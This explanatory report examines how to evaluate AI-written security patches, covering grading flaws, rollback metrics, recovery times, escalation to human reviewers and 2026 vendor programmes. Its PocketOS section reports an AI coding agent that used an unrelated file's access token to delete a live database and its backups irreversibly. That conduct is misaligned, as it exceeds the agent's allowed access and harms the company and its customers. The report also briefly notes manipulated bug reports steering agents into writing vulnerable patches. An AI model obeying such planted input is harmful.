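The most damaging criticism of the study concerns its graders. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), an openly hostile post by Davi Ottenheimer on the flyingpenguin blog, accuses the company of deceiving the public for profit. The post's evidence falls well short of supporting that accusation, since the researchers disclosed the problems themselves. But the post highlights results in the paper that 1Password's summary omits.

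The automatic grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time, which leaves roughly one grade in three in doubt. If this figure covers all five classes, it is better than chance, because two graders who assigned classes at random in the published proportions would agree about 35% of the time.

The grading went wrong on Copy Fail because the graders' only reference was the Linux developers' first fix, which was itself faulty. It contained an off-by-one error (the code counted one too many or one too few), which the developers corrected in their next change. According to flyingpenguin, 129 of 400 ChatGPT patches and 119 of 383 Claude patches contained the same error. The researchers found these 248 patches by comparing the code with the corrected fix, but the graders had caught only 24 of them. If the error counts as a vulnerability, including the other 224 would raise the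 share of patches with new flaws from 4.5% to about 8%.

The Chrome flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. flyingpenguin reports that around 40% of the patches with the right overall design only moved this error into a callback, a function that runs later. The graders accepted many of these as clean fixes.

Both mistakes made the models look better than they were. The true share of clean fixes for these six flaws may well be below 26.0%, though the graders could also have rejected some good patches.

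Anthropic, which makes one of the two models, told 1Password that generating patches had outpaced verifying them. It recommended verifying a patch by running the software rather than relying on inspection, and keeping experts as the final reviewers for now. This advice also applies to the study's own grading. But running the software exposes only the flaws that the inputs trigger. In the Chrome case, replaying the original attack might have missed the error in its new location, and somebody would have had to write a test that reached the callback.

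### Hard flaws and default settings

Other criticisms suggest that the study understated how well the models would perform in everyday use. The researchers deliberately chose flaws with complicated fixes, but an operator's backlog will usually contain many flaws simpler than Copy Fail. In the Java study described earlier, Al-Maamari found that flaws with larger human fixes were harder for the model (a correlation of −0.331). The model fixed 45% of infinite loops, which often need a mechanical repair, but none of the input-validation flaws, where it had to work out what the software should accept.

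1Password says the share of clean fixes varied considerably among the six flaws, which limits what the large number of patches can show. A thousand attempts at one flaw give a precise rate for that flaw but little information about others. Replacing a flaw that the models never repaired with one they always repaired would have raised the overall share by about 17 percentage points.

The models also ran at their default effort settings and under cost limits. 1Password replies that it wanted to model the constraints developers plausibly face, including wrong information about the cause. It accepts that these constraints may have limited what the tools could produce, and proposes testing whether stronger verification would improve the results. This defence is fair if the 26.0% describes ordinary use of the two models on hard flaws. It does not support the broader claim in the paper's abstract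 that highly automated repair systems appear more likely to cause harm than to fix known flaws, because a company building such a system would probably pay for more checking than the default settings provide. CyberScoop adds that the study did not cover newer models with stronger security skills, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Accounts of what the researchers expected conflict. Tarre (2026), in *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds*, reports that they expected the models to fix more than 67% of the flaws, partly because the models would probably know the projects' code. 1Password's page gives the same figure. But in the paper, Mierczuk and colleagues say they expected the models to fail or add new flaws more than 30% of the time. The results match only the second prediction.

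Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticises 1Password's paper for claiming that there is "very little prior work" in its area without citing Meta's AutoPatchBench. She also found arithmetic errors in the paper, and notes that Trail of Bits had criticised the benchmark as misleading a week earlier. Trail of Bits has an interest in the dispute because it was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a programme for repairing open-source software, and 1Password's paper examines two of that programme's patches. 1Password has released all 6,480 patches and its software, so critics can check the grades.

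### How often official fixes fail

The study has no human success rate to compare with the 26.0%. It judged the models' patches against the official fixes, so the official fixes could not fail. Yet the first official fix for Copy Fail had an error. flyingpenguin cites another example from the paper, in which the developers of the web server freenginx replaced a patch from Trail of Bits with one that let a client crash the server.

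*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) compares official fixes with AI patches more directly. It covers flaws in which an application fails to check whether a user is allowed to do something, and finds defects in four official patches. The patch for CVE-2022-4684 put the check in the wrong place and did not stop the known attack. Another official patch failed a functional test because it called a security function that was faulty in that version of the software.

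Apache InLong moves data between systems. Its developers had fixed a flaw disclosed in 2023 but left a related deletion function, `forceDelete`, open to the same kind of attack. Some of the AI patches for the 2023 flaw also protected `forceDelete`, although nobody had asked the models to look at it. The researchers reported the problem, and an official fix came out on 22 June 2026.

These cases show that an evaluator should also try the known attacks on the official fix, and look for related code that it missed, before using it to judge other patches. They don't show that models repair flaws better than developers do. The paper concludes that AI patches remain limited for this type of flaw, and four defective official patches don't establish a failure rate.

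### New flaws from ordinary bug fixes

Evaluators can easily overlook newly introduced vulnerabilities. A proof of vulnerability tests only for the old flaw, and a program can pass every regression test and still allow unauthorized access. The 4.5% figure in the 1Password study came from graders who knew where the old flaw was and were looking for problems, yet they still missed most of the Copy Fail errors.

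Fixing a bug unrelated to security can also introduce a vulnerability. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) compares AI-written patches with developers' own fixes for more than 20,000 SWE-bench issues. Llama 3.3, working without an agent's tools, introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the developers did.

That ratio alone is not enough to predict how many vulnerabilities an operator should expect, because the number also depends on how often developers' own fixes add one and how many patches the operator merges. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

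Sajadi and colleagues also tested three agent frameworks on a subset of the issues. They found that the agents' patches introduced a significant number of vulnerabilities too, particularly when the agents had more autonomy.

The risk also depends on the task. CyberScoop reports that the security company Veracode tested 100 models on writing code and found a common type of vulnerability in 44% of the tests. Writing new code offers more chances to add a vulnerability than changing a few lines of a mature project, so this rate is a poor guide to how often repairs add one.

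All these studies concern accidental flaws. Research from 2025 also found that manipulated bug reports can lead agents to write vulnerable patches that pass all the tests.

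## Two failures in production: measuring rollback and recovery

Two production failures left public records of what happened after a bad change went live, which tests on unreleased patches can't provide. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but some of the machines it had crashed stayed down for days. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, which got its data back about two days later. Neither failure came from an AI patching system. CrowdStrike's staff had released new detection rules, and PocketOS's agent was doing a routine task unrelated to any security flaw.

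### CrowdStrike: withdrawn in 78 minutes

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. The company regularly sends it new detection rules, which are configuration data rather than program code. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released two new rules for Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July.

Rules of this type had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Earlier rules had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so Falcon read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the automated tests had also used the wildcard, and that the program for checking new rules was built on the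 mistaken assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values. Four earlier rules of this type had worked in production without revealing the problem.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty rules at 05:27, which protected any machine that came online later. By then the rules had reached about 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of the total, according to Microsoft's figure in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. This averages about 109,000 devices for each of the 78 minutes the rules were live.

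Machines that had already crashed were much harder to repair. Each had to stay online long enough to receive the corrected file, and many crashed again first. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* directed their owners to a separate workaround. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of Windows sensors (copies of Falcon, one per machine) online was more than 97% of its pre-release level by the afternoon of 24 July in California, nearly six days after the release. It was about 99% on 29 July, nearly 11 days after the release, or 200 times as long as the withdrawal had taken. Since the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, recovery may have been complete by then.

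These percentages cover all Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed, so they make recovery look faster than it was for affected customers. If a quarter of the machines had crashed, 12% of those would still have been down when 97% of all sensors were online. CrowdStrike did not publish the share of crashed machines that were working again on each date, the figure a hospital or airline would have needed.

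### PocketOS: a deletion with no undo

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. An AI agent deleted its production data on Friday, 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with login credentials.

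The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It sent the command using an access token it found in an unrelated file, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held both the live database and the backups Crane relied on.

A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent instead used Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the API carried out deletions immediately, with no way to undo them.

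Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. He then restored a three-month-old backup, which got the software running again but without any of the bookings made since. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

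Railway recovered the data from disaster backups it also kept at another site. Abdelwahab says the customer is back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says the data was restored "apparently in full". Neither account explains how PocketOS combined the recovered data with the bookings it took over the weekend using the old backup.

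The recovery time depends on which start and end events an evaluator chooses. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said publicly that restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. The software was running again on old data within about 30 hours. The missing bookings were restored on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Two days seems the fairest figure, because the software was barely usable without those bookings.

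An early record can also be wrong about the damage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry dated 27 April with an AI-generated summary, lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". But the 30 hours was the time Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post, and his customers were already using the old backup by then. The summary also omits the recovery.

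### Seven measures

The two failures suggest seven measures. The limits and windows in the table are examples, and each operator would set its own. All times run from the start of the failure.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Observation window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback rate | Fixes withdrawn | Fixes deployed | 30 days after each deployment |
| Time to detection | Failures noticed within 10 minutes | All failures found, including those found late | 30 days after each deployment |
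| Time to withdrawal | Failed fixes withdrawn within 1 hour | All failed fixes | 30 days after each deployment |
| Recovery time | Affected machines working again within 4 hours | All affected machines | Until every machine works or its owner gives up on it |
| Rollbacks that restore the earlier state | Rollbacks after which software and data match a record made before the change | All attempted rollbacks | 24 hours after each rollback |
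| Actions that cannot be undone | Actions with no tested way to reverse them | All actions that changed the live system | The whole evaluation period |
| Systems reached before detection | Machines that had received the fix when someone noticed the failure | All machines due to receive it | From first deployment to detection |

The table gives each of the three times as the share of cases within a limit, because an average would leave out machines that have not recovered yet, and those are the worst cases. An operator should also publish the median and the longest time so far. The detection measure will always look somewhat better than it should, because its denominator leaves out failures that nobody has noticed.

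CrowdStrike's review gives the time when the company withdrew the update, but not when staff noticed the crashes. Detection therefore took less than 78 minutes, and nobody outside the company can tell how the delay was divided between noticing the problem and acting on it. The distinction matters to an operator because better monitoring would shorten only the time to detection.

The PocketOS failure shows why restoring the earlier state should be measured separately. Crane's first restoration technically succeeded, but the data was three months old. If a log had recorded only "restored from backup", the restoration would have counted as a success.

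The deletion should also count as irreversible, even though Railway later reversed it. The agent had no way to undo the command when it sent it, and recovery depended on backups that Crane had not been counting on. The same deletion through the website would have been reversible, so an evaluator has to classify each action by the route the system used. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, which makes them reversible only if the customer notices within that time.

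### Releasing a fix in stages

Staged deployment limits how many systems a bad fix reaches before anyone detects the failure. The operator installs the fix on a small group of machines, often called a canary, and watches them for a set time. If nothing goes wrong, the operator installs the fix on a larger group, or ring, and watches again.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages. Its own staff received them first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company released detection rules without these stages because it had designed the rules for responding quickly to new threats. After the outage, it added canary testing and successive deployment rings for the rules, with a waiting period after each ring, and gave customers more control over when they received them.

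In a hypothetical rollout, a fix goes to 10,000 of an operator's million machines immediately, to 100,000 in total after an hour, and to all of them after two hours. If staff notice a failure after 20 minutes, the fix has reached 1% of the machines. After 90 minutes it has reached 10%, and after three hours it has reached them all. The wait between stages therefore has to be longer than the operator normally takes to detect a failure.

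A small first ring would probably have exposed CrowdStrike's fault, since the affected machines crashed soon after receiving the file. Staged rollout works less well when a fix slowly leaks memory or occasionally corrupts a record. It also depends on the first ring resembling the rest, and a fix that works on a few hundred office laptops may still fail on a hospital's servers.

With security fixes, waiting also leaves machines in the later rings vulnerable, and attackers can study a released fix to work out the flaw it closes. An operator might reasonably shorten the waits for a flaw that attackers are already using, and accept that a bad fix would then reach more machines.

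### What a low rollback rate can hide

Suppose two operators each deploy the same 1,000 fixes, and 10 of them damage their services. The first operator notices and withdraws nine, for a rollback rate of 0.9%. The second has poor monitoring and notices only two. It withdraws one and keeps the other because attackers are using the flaw that the fix closes. Its rollback rate is only 0.1%, but it still has nine damaging fixes in place.

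The second operator may have been right to keep the fix it knew was harmful. Undoing a security fix usually reopens the flaw, so an operator may prefer a slow or partly broken service to a vulnerable one. Anyone who went back to an older PyYAML because version 5.4 had removed the dangerous tags would have faced this choice. An operator should record how long each rollback left the flaw open and whether another defence, such as blocking outside access, protected the service during that time.

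A high rate is also ambiguous, because it may come from bad fixes or from monitoring that raises false alarms, as with the Cyber Grand Challenge finalist whose automated rollback sometimes withdrew good replacements. Operators could check for both by inspecting random samples of the fixes they kept and those they withdrew.

A rollback rate counted by update also doesn't show how many machines each failure affected. CrowdStrike's July update crashed millions of machines, but it was a single withdrawal, so in a year with 1,000 updates it would have added only 0.1 percentage points to the rate.

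Qualys, which sells patch management software, reports in *Zero-Day Remediation Meets Operational Resiliency* that its systems deployed 150 million patches in the past year, 40 million of them fully autonomously, with "a rollback rate below 0.1%". It gives no numerator, denominator or observation window for that rate. A "patch" here probably means one installation on one machine, because there are nowhere near 150 million different patches. On that reading, the rate means fewer than 150,000 rollbacks, or fewer than 40,000 if it covers only the autonomous installations. A single bad patch that disabled 100,000 machines would account for only about 0.07% of the 150 million installations.

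A buyer should ask Qualys how long it monitored each machine, and whether a repair by hand counts as a rollback. A machine that can't start can't run an automatic rollback, so the most serious failures could be missing from the figure. Qualys also says it deploys patches autonomously when it rates them highly reliable, and holds riskier ones for closer checks. The rate for the autonomous group, if Qualys published one, would therefore be weak evidence about riskier patches. Most of these patches presumably came from software vendors, so the rate is also poor evidence about fixes written by an AI system.

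### STRATUS and the rule against making things worse

Researchers have begun to build AI agents that can undo their own repairs to cloud services. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with four agents: one detects failures, one diagnoses them, one attempts repairs, and one undoes repairs that fail. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read the state of the service. STRATUS handles faults such as crashed components and wrong settings, not security flaws.

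The system follows a rule called transactional no-regression, which depends on a score for how badly the service is doing:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × breached service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the importance of each term, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the service. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS calculates the severity again. It keeps the repair if severity is the same or lower. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.

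In one of the paper's examples, severity starts at 15. The repair agent shuts down a component, installs a faulty version and restarts it, and severity climbs to 24 and then 30. Since 30 is more than 15, the undo agent restores the earlier version and severity returns to 15. In another example, moving work off a failing machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9. STRATUS keeps this repair, which a system that stopped when severity first rose would have abandoned.

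Chen and colleagues prove that a repair attempt never leaves severity higher than it was at the start. Each attempt either finishes no worse than it began or is undone, and the same then holds for the next attempt. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the service at a time and that undoing restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS tries to guarantee the second assumption by refusing any action it can't undo or replacing it with a reversible one, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

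Both production failures would have broken the assumption about undoing. CrowdStrike had the correct file, but the crashed machines could not reliably receive it. The PocketOS agent took an action with no undo. STRATUS's rules are meant to block such an action, but Chen and colleagues accept that the rules may miss some destructive commands. They also say that perfect undo remains difficult where an action affects an application's own data or something outside the system. For example, restoring a database does not recall an email or reverse a payment. Railway's delayed deletion works even if the agent's own rules fail.

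The guarantee also covers only the state after each attempt. The intermediate states that Chen and colleagues describe as hidden are hidden only from the other agents. In the first example, customers would have had worse service while severity was at 30. An evaluator should therefore add up the disruption during failed attempts as well as check the final state.

The severity score does not count open vulnerabilities, so it would need a term for them before anyone used it for security patches. Without one, a fragile fix that triggered no alerts would pass, while a sound fix that slowed the service enough to breach a service-level agreement might fail. STRATUS would then restore the vulnerable version.

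STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Chen and colleagues credit much of this improvement to the undo agent, which lets the system try another repair after a bad one. The comparison counts only successful repairs, so it does not show how often an undo restored the exact earlier state.

### Benchmarks for cloud-repair agents

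Later benchmarks are harder. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) consider AIOpsLab and ITBench oversimplified, although several of them also worked on STRATUS. Their benchmark, *SREGym*, has 90 problems on running services, with unrelated minor faults added as distractions. An agent succeeds if it resolves the fault and the service becomes healthy again, which the harness checks partly by measuring the share of user requests that succeed. They tested STRATUS and two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with several newer models, and success rates ranged from 40.4% to 78.5%.

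One of the problems shows why removing the cause of a failure may not end it. In a hotel booking service, each part gives up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. The harness sends 3,000 requests a second and briefly overloads the processor. Requests start to time out, and the retries then create so much traffic that the service stays down after the processor has recovered. An operator who withdrew a slow patch could face the same situation and would count the rollback as complete while customers were still getting errors.

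Clark and colleagues score whether the service ends up healthy, so an agent that fails but cleanly undoes its changes gets the same score as one that fails and leaves the service worse. A benchmark for autonomous patching would need to distinguish these outcomes, since an operator can try again after a clean rollback but may need days to recover from a damaged service.

Two other projects test earlier steps. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) introduces faults into a service under continuous traffic without notifying the agent. The agent has to detect each fault from its effects, so the benchmark could measure time to detection. Some of the faults are plausible-looking code changes that reach the service through the normal release process, as a bad patch would. The same seed always produces the same sequence of faults, so agents can be compared fairly.

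*ARBITER* (2026) tests whether a controller detects that it should roll back. The researchers release a bad version of one component that uses far too much processor time. A controller that monitors only processor use may add more machines, which costs money and leaves the bad version running. The correct response is to detect the recent release and roll it back.

There is less evidence from agents in real use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, cites one system, DualLane, that had a 7.1% rate of agent-caused errors after more than a year in production. That is far higher than Qualys's rollback rate, but the two rates measure different things. Every production report in the survey came from the operator that built the agent, and nobody has independently replicated the results.

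### Testing fixes on copies of hospital equipment

Hospitals have particular reason to want a reliable way to recover from a bad fix. ARPA-H says that health care technology can take more than a year to patch at scale, partly because hospitals can't easily take devices out of service to test and update them. Its Universal Patching and Remediation for Autonomous Defense (UPGRADE) programme aims to cut that time to days. ARPA-H announced more than $50 million for the programme at its launch.

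ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* describes goals and designs but reports no results. It names ten teams and an initial commitment of up to $43 million, with payments tied to milestones. Northeastern University plans detailed digital twins, or software copies of devices, for a whole hospital system, so staff can see a patch's effects before installing it. Georgia Tech plans to emulate many types of device and to automate the development, testing and deployment of fixes. Aarno Labs intends to supply automatically generated fixes with mathematical proofs of their properties, and Trail of Bits plans to create and check several different fixes for each flaw.

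A hospital could use digital twins to test rollbacks as well as patches. Staff could install a fix on a simulated infusion pump, interrupt the installation halfway, and check whether the pump returns to its earlier settings. They could repeat this hundreds of times to measure how often rollback succeeds before they need it on a real pump.

How useful such a rehearsal is depends on how closely the copy matches the device and which inputs the testers try. CrowdStrike had stress-tested its new type of rule in a staging environment with a variety of operating systems, and the rule passed. The tests didn't expose the missing value because they used a wildcard in the last field.

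## When the system should hand over to a person

An operator can prevent some rollbacks by having the system escalate doubtful cases to a person before anything goes live. The system misses an escalation when it acts on a case that needed a person, for example by deploying a patch that leaves the flaw open. It can also escalate needlessly, handing over a case it would have handled correctly.

### Counting both kinds of error

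In an invented example, a company has 100 new flaws to fix every week. Its repair system would patch 70 correctly and 30 wrongly, so those 30 need a person. Each review takes two hours, and staff have 100 hours a week for reviews.

| Policy | Cases acted on | Wrong patches deployed | Needless escalations | Review work per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 hours |
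| Escalate everything | 0 | 0 | 70 | 200 hours |
| Escalate doubtful cases | 60 | 6 | 16 | 80 hours |

A system that escalates every case deploys no wrong patches, but it also repairs nothing. It creates twice as much review work as the staff can do, so the queue grows by 50 cases every week and decisions take longer and longer. If the system escalates only the doubtful cases, six wrong patches get through, but staff can finish the reviews within the week.

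Four rates describe the trade-off:

coverage = cases acted on ÷ all cases

error rate = wrong actions ÷ cases acted on

missed-escalation rate = wrong actions ÷ cases that needed a person

needless-escalation rate = needless escalations ÷ cases the system would have handled correctly

For the third policy, these are 60%, 10%, 20% and 23%. The same six wrong patches give an error rate of 10% and a missed-escalation rate of 20%, so a report should state which rate it uses. It should also give the time from handover to a person's decision and the total reviewer hours, including those spent on needless escalations.

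Needless escalations are hard to count because normally nobody sees what the system would have done otherwise. An evaluator can take a random sample of escalated cases, have the system finish its patches without deploying them, and grade them. The AI Cyber Challenge penalised wrong patches, which gave teams a mild reason for caution, but its scores did not measure how many withheld patches would have been right.

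### Google's two filters

In *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), Google tested whether models can make these decisions by adding two filters to a repair agent that works on Google's code. An abstention filter screens out bugs the agent is unlikely to fix before it tries them, and a validation filter rejects doubtful patches afterwards. Developers still review every patch that gets through, so the experiment measures how well the filters save reviewers' time, not whether developers could safely skip the review.

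The main set contains 174 bugs that people reported, each with a known fix and a test hidden from the agent. The bugs come from general software development, so security flaws may be a small minority. The agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, tried each bug 20 times. About 11% of its attempts passed the hidden test, and 47 bugs (27%) had at least one successful attempt.

The abstention filter uses a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which reads only the bug's title and description and predicts whether the agent will succeed. If the predicted probability of success is below 50%, the agent doesn't attempt the bug. The prompt includes five guidelines that the researchers drew up from 50 other bugs, such as whether the report points to the exact code and whether the fix is likely to be small. The success rate on the remaining bugs was 21% with the guidelines and 17% without them.

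The validation filter first builds the patched code and runs the related tests. It drops any attempt in which the agent's last test run failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes a specification for a correct fix, using the bug report and the original versions of the files the agent edited. In a separate step, the model judges the patch against that specification and gives a confidence score. Cambronero and colleagues tried three rules for accepting patches: every patch the model approved, only those with scores in the top quarter, and only those in the top tenth.

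The success rate was 14% for patches that had passed the build and regression tests. Validation alone raised it to 29% at the strictest setting. The table shows the effect of adding validation after abstention. The last two columns are estimates of what developers would get from one randomly chosen attempt per remaining bug.

| Filters | Bugs left | Success rate | Good patches | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
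| None | 174 | 11% | 20 | 154 |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% | 8 | 31 |
| Abstention, then any approved patch | 33 | 29% | 10 | 23 |
| Abstention, then the top quarter | 25 | 35% | 9 | 16 |
| Abstention, then the top tenth | 12 | 53% | 6 | 6 |

With both filters at their strictest, developers would see about one good patch for every bad one (53% good), instead of one for every eight failures. But coverage would fall to 7% of the bugs, and the number of good patches would fall by about two-thirds. The 53% is also uncertain because it comes from only 12 bugs. Even if it is accurate, the system would be wrong almost half the time, so it would be useful only to someone who reads its patches before deploying them.

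### Good fixes that the filters rejected

The published rates imply that the abstention filter kept about 17 of the 47 bugs the agent could fix and rejected the other 30. If a bug fixed once in 20 attempts counts as fixable, the needless-escalation rate is 64%. Some of the 30 may have been fixed only once, and rejecting those would have given up only a small chance of a fix.

The validation filter also rejected many good patches. Of the patches that passed the hidden test, it accepted 54% when the model's approval was enough, 36% when the score had to be in the top quarter, and 16% when it had to be in the top tenth. Rejecting a good patch loses only the time it would have saved if a developer fixes the bug anyway, but otherwise the bug stays in the software.

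The filter still approved some bad patches at its strictest setting. According to one bug report, a number should have appeared without its decimal point in a particular case. The agent removed the decimal point everywhere by changing a single constant. The generated specification also omitted the restriction, so the filter approved the patch. A model that writes a specification from a vague report can misread the report in the same way as the agent.

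The quality of the report also affected which bugs the agent attempted. Reports that passed the abstention filter were longer than those it rejected (1,239 characters on average, compared with 772) and contained more names from the code. A detailed report that gives the wrong cause might therefore pass the filter easily, and in the 1Password study, wrong guidance of this kind led to many more failed patches.

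Cambronero and colleagues also tested validation on 198 null-pointer bugs, in which a Java program tries to use an object that does not exist. The share of patches that people accepted rose from 38% to 62% at the strictest setting.

The gain was smaller for 50 bugs found by sanitizers, which are the closest to the security flaws in earlier sections. Each bug came with a test that reproduced the failure, much like a proof of vulnerability. People accepted 50% of the patches that passed this test, and strict validation raised the share to 62%. When reviewers could look at four patches per bug, they found an acceptable one 74% of the time without the model's help and less often with it.

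For data races, in which parallel operations interfere, every version of the filter did slightly worse than the reproduction test alone. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that some patches stopped the race by adding a lock that made other work wait. The model may accept such a patch even though a developer who cares about speed might reject it.

### What the 2026 programmes publish

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ran large programmes that used AI to find or repair software vulnerabilities, and all three had people check at least some of the results. Their public figures cover only part of what an operator would need to know about this human review.

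Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April, mainly finds flaws and reports them to maintainers. According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), its models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real bugs. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the flaws (12%). In May, a post on the Openwall security mailing list (2026) quoted earlier totals of 1,596 reports and 97 patched flaws (6%).

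Maintainers released the 629 patches, and Anthropic does not say how many came from an AI system. It also gives no count of the patches it proposed or the ones maintainers rejected. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference.

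As part of its security effort, Daybreak, OpenAI runs a repair programme called Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits. Early November figures from Trail of Bits show 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases. The programme had written patches for 679 of them. Maintainers had merged 472 (70%), and the other 207 were still open. The figures include no rejected patches, so either maintainers had rejected none, or the total excludes them and the 70% is too high.

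An earlier OpenAI count, from about August, listed 858 issues and 263 patches, 143 of them accepted. The share of patches accepted has since risen from 54% to 70%, but the number of issues without a patch has more than doubled, from 595 to 1,376. Neither count describes an autonomous system, because people do part of the work. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says that security engineers review findings before they reach maintainers, and Trail of Bits offers each selected project a full week of an engineer's time.

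No figures for Google's Project Fortify appear to be public. ODSC's *AI-Assisted Patching Lessons From Google's Project Fortify* suggests that a reviewer first run a test that exposes the flaw in the deployed version, then run it again on the patched one. The reviewer would still need to check that legitimate requests get through.

CodeMender is a repair agent from Google DeepMind. In the version for customers, a model judges each patch and a developer must approve every change, according to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026). CodeMender also writes patches for flaws that OSS-Fuzz finds in open-source projects. Kilian and Ingram (2026) say in *From Finding to Fixing* that Google's engineers review these patches "as a temporary measure" during the beta phase. If Google stops this review, a project's maintainers will be the first people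 to read the patches. The pipeline withholds patches from projects that restrict AI-written code.

| | Glasswing | Patch the Planet | CodeMender for OSS-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 5,087 | 2,055 | Not given |
| Patches proposed | Not given | 679 | Not given |
| Patches accepted | Not given (629 flaws patched) | 472 | Not given |
| Patches rejected | Not given | Not given | Not given |
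| Patches awaiting a decision | Not given | 207 | Not given |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 4,458 | 1,376 | Not given |
| Reviewer hours | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Google (2024) reported that an early experiment resolved 15% of the bugs it targeted. This figure can't replace the missing acceptance rates because it is a share of bugs, not of the patches reviewers saw, and the models used are long out of date.

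### How much work reviewers face

The Chrome browser team gave a rare estimate of reviewer time, reported in Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*. A person used to need 5 to 30 minutes to triage one security report. At that rate, triaging Glasswing's 37,966 candidates would take about 3,200 to 19,000 hours, before anyone wrote or reviewed a patch. Chrome has since automated triage, which the team estimates saves hundreds of developer hours a month. Other agents write several candidate patches, choose the best and test it before a person reviews it.

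If each of the 72 codebases in Patch the Planet received its engineer's week, at 40 hours each, the programme used roughly six engineer-hours per merged patch. This includes the time spent finding flaws but excludes the maintainers' time.

Maintainers have already struggled with the volume of findings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) reported that some had asked the company to send its findings more slowly. It put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 such flaws by the time of the update, so the average presumably leaves out those taking longest.

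Skipping the first review saves the finder's time but can add to the maintainers' work. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the outside firms' check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers received 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service. The maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. The firms' 94.2% figure is not directly comparable with the curl results because it includes real bugs that a maintainer might decline to fix.

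Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered its totals in November after finding that many reported flaws duplicated its other findings. Anthropic counts only repeats of its own findings as duplicates, though VulnCheck had taken their growing number as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. In either case, a maintainer who reads two reports of one flaw wastes some time.

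### When a review is worth the wait

Supporters of human review argue that people catch errors that tests miss. Critics reply that the flaw stays open while a patch waits, and that overloaded reviewers approve patches too readily. A simple rule shows how these arguments fit together. Escalation is worthwhile if:

chance the patch is wrong × chance the reviewer notices × cost of a wrong patch > cost of the review + cost of waiting

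Suppose a wrong patch harms a company as much as losing 100 hours of work, and reviewers notice 80% of wrong patches. If a review takes two hours and the wait does harm equivalent to another two, the company should send reviewers any patch with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If attackers are already using the flaw and the wait does 30 hours of harm instead, the threshold rises to 40%. If the wait does only two hours of harm but hurried reviewers notice just 20% of wrong patches, the threshold is 20%.

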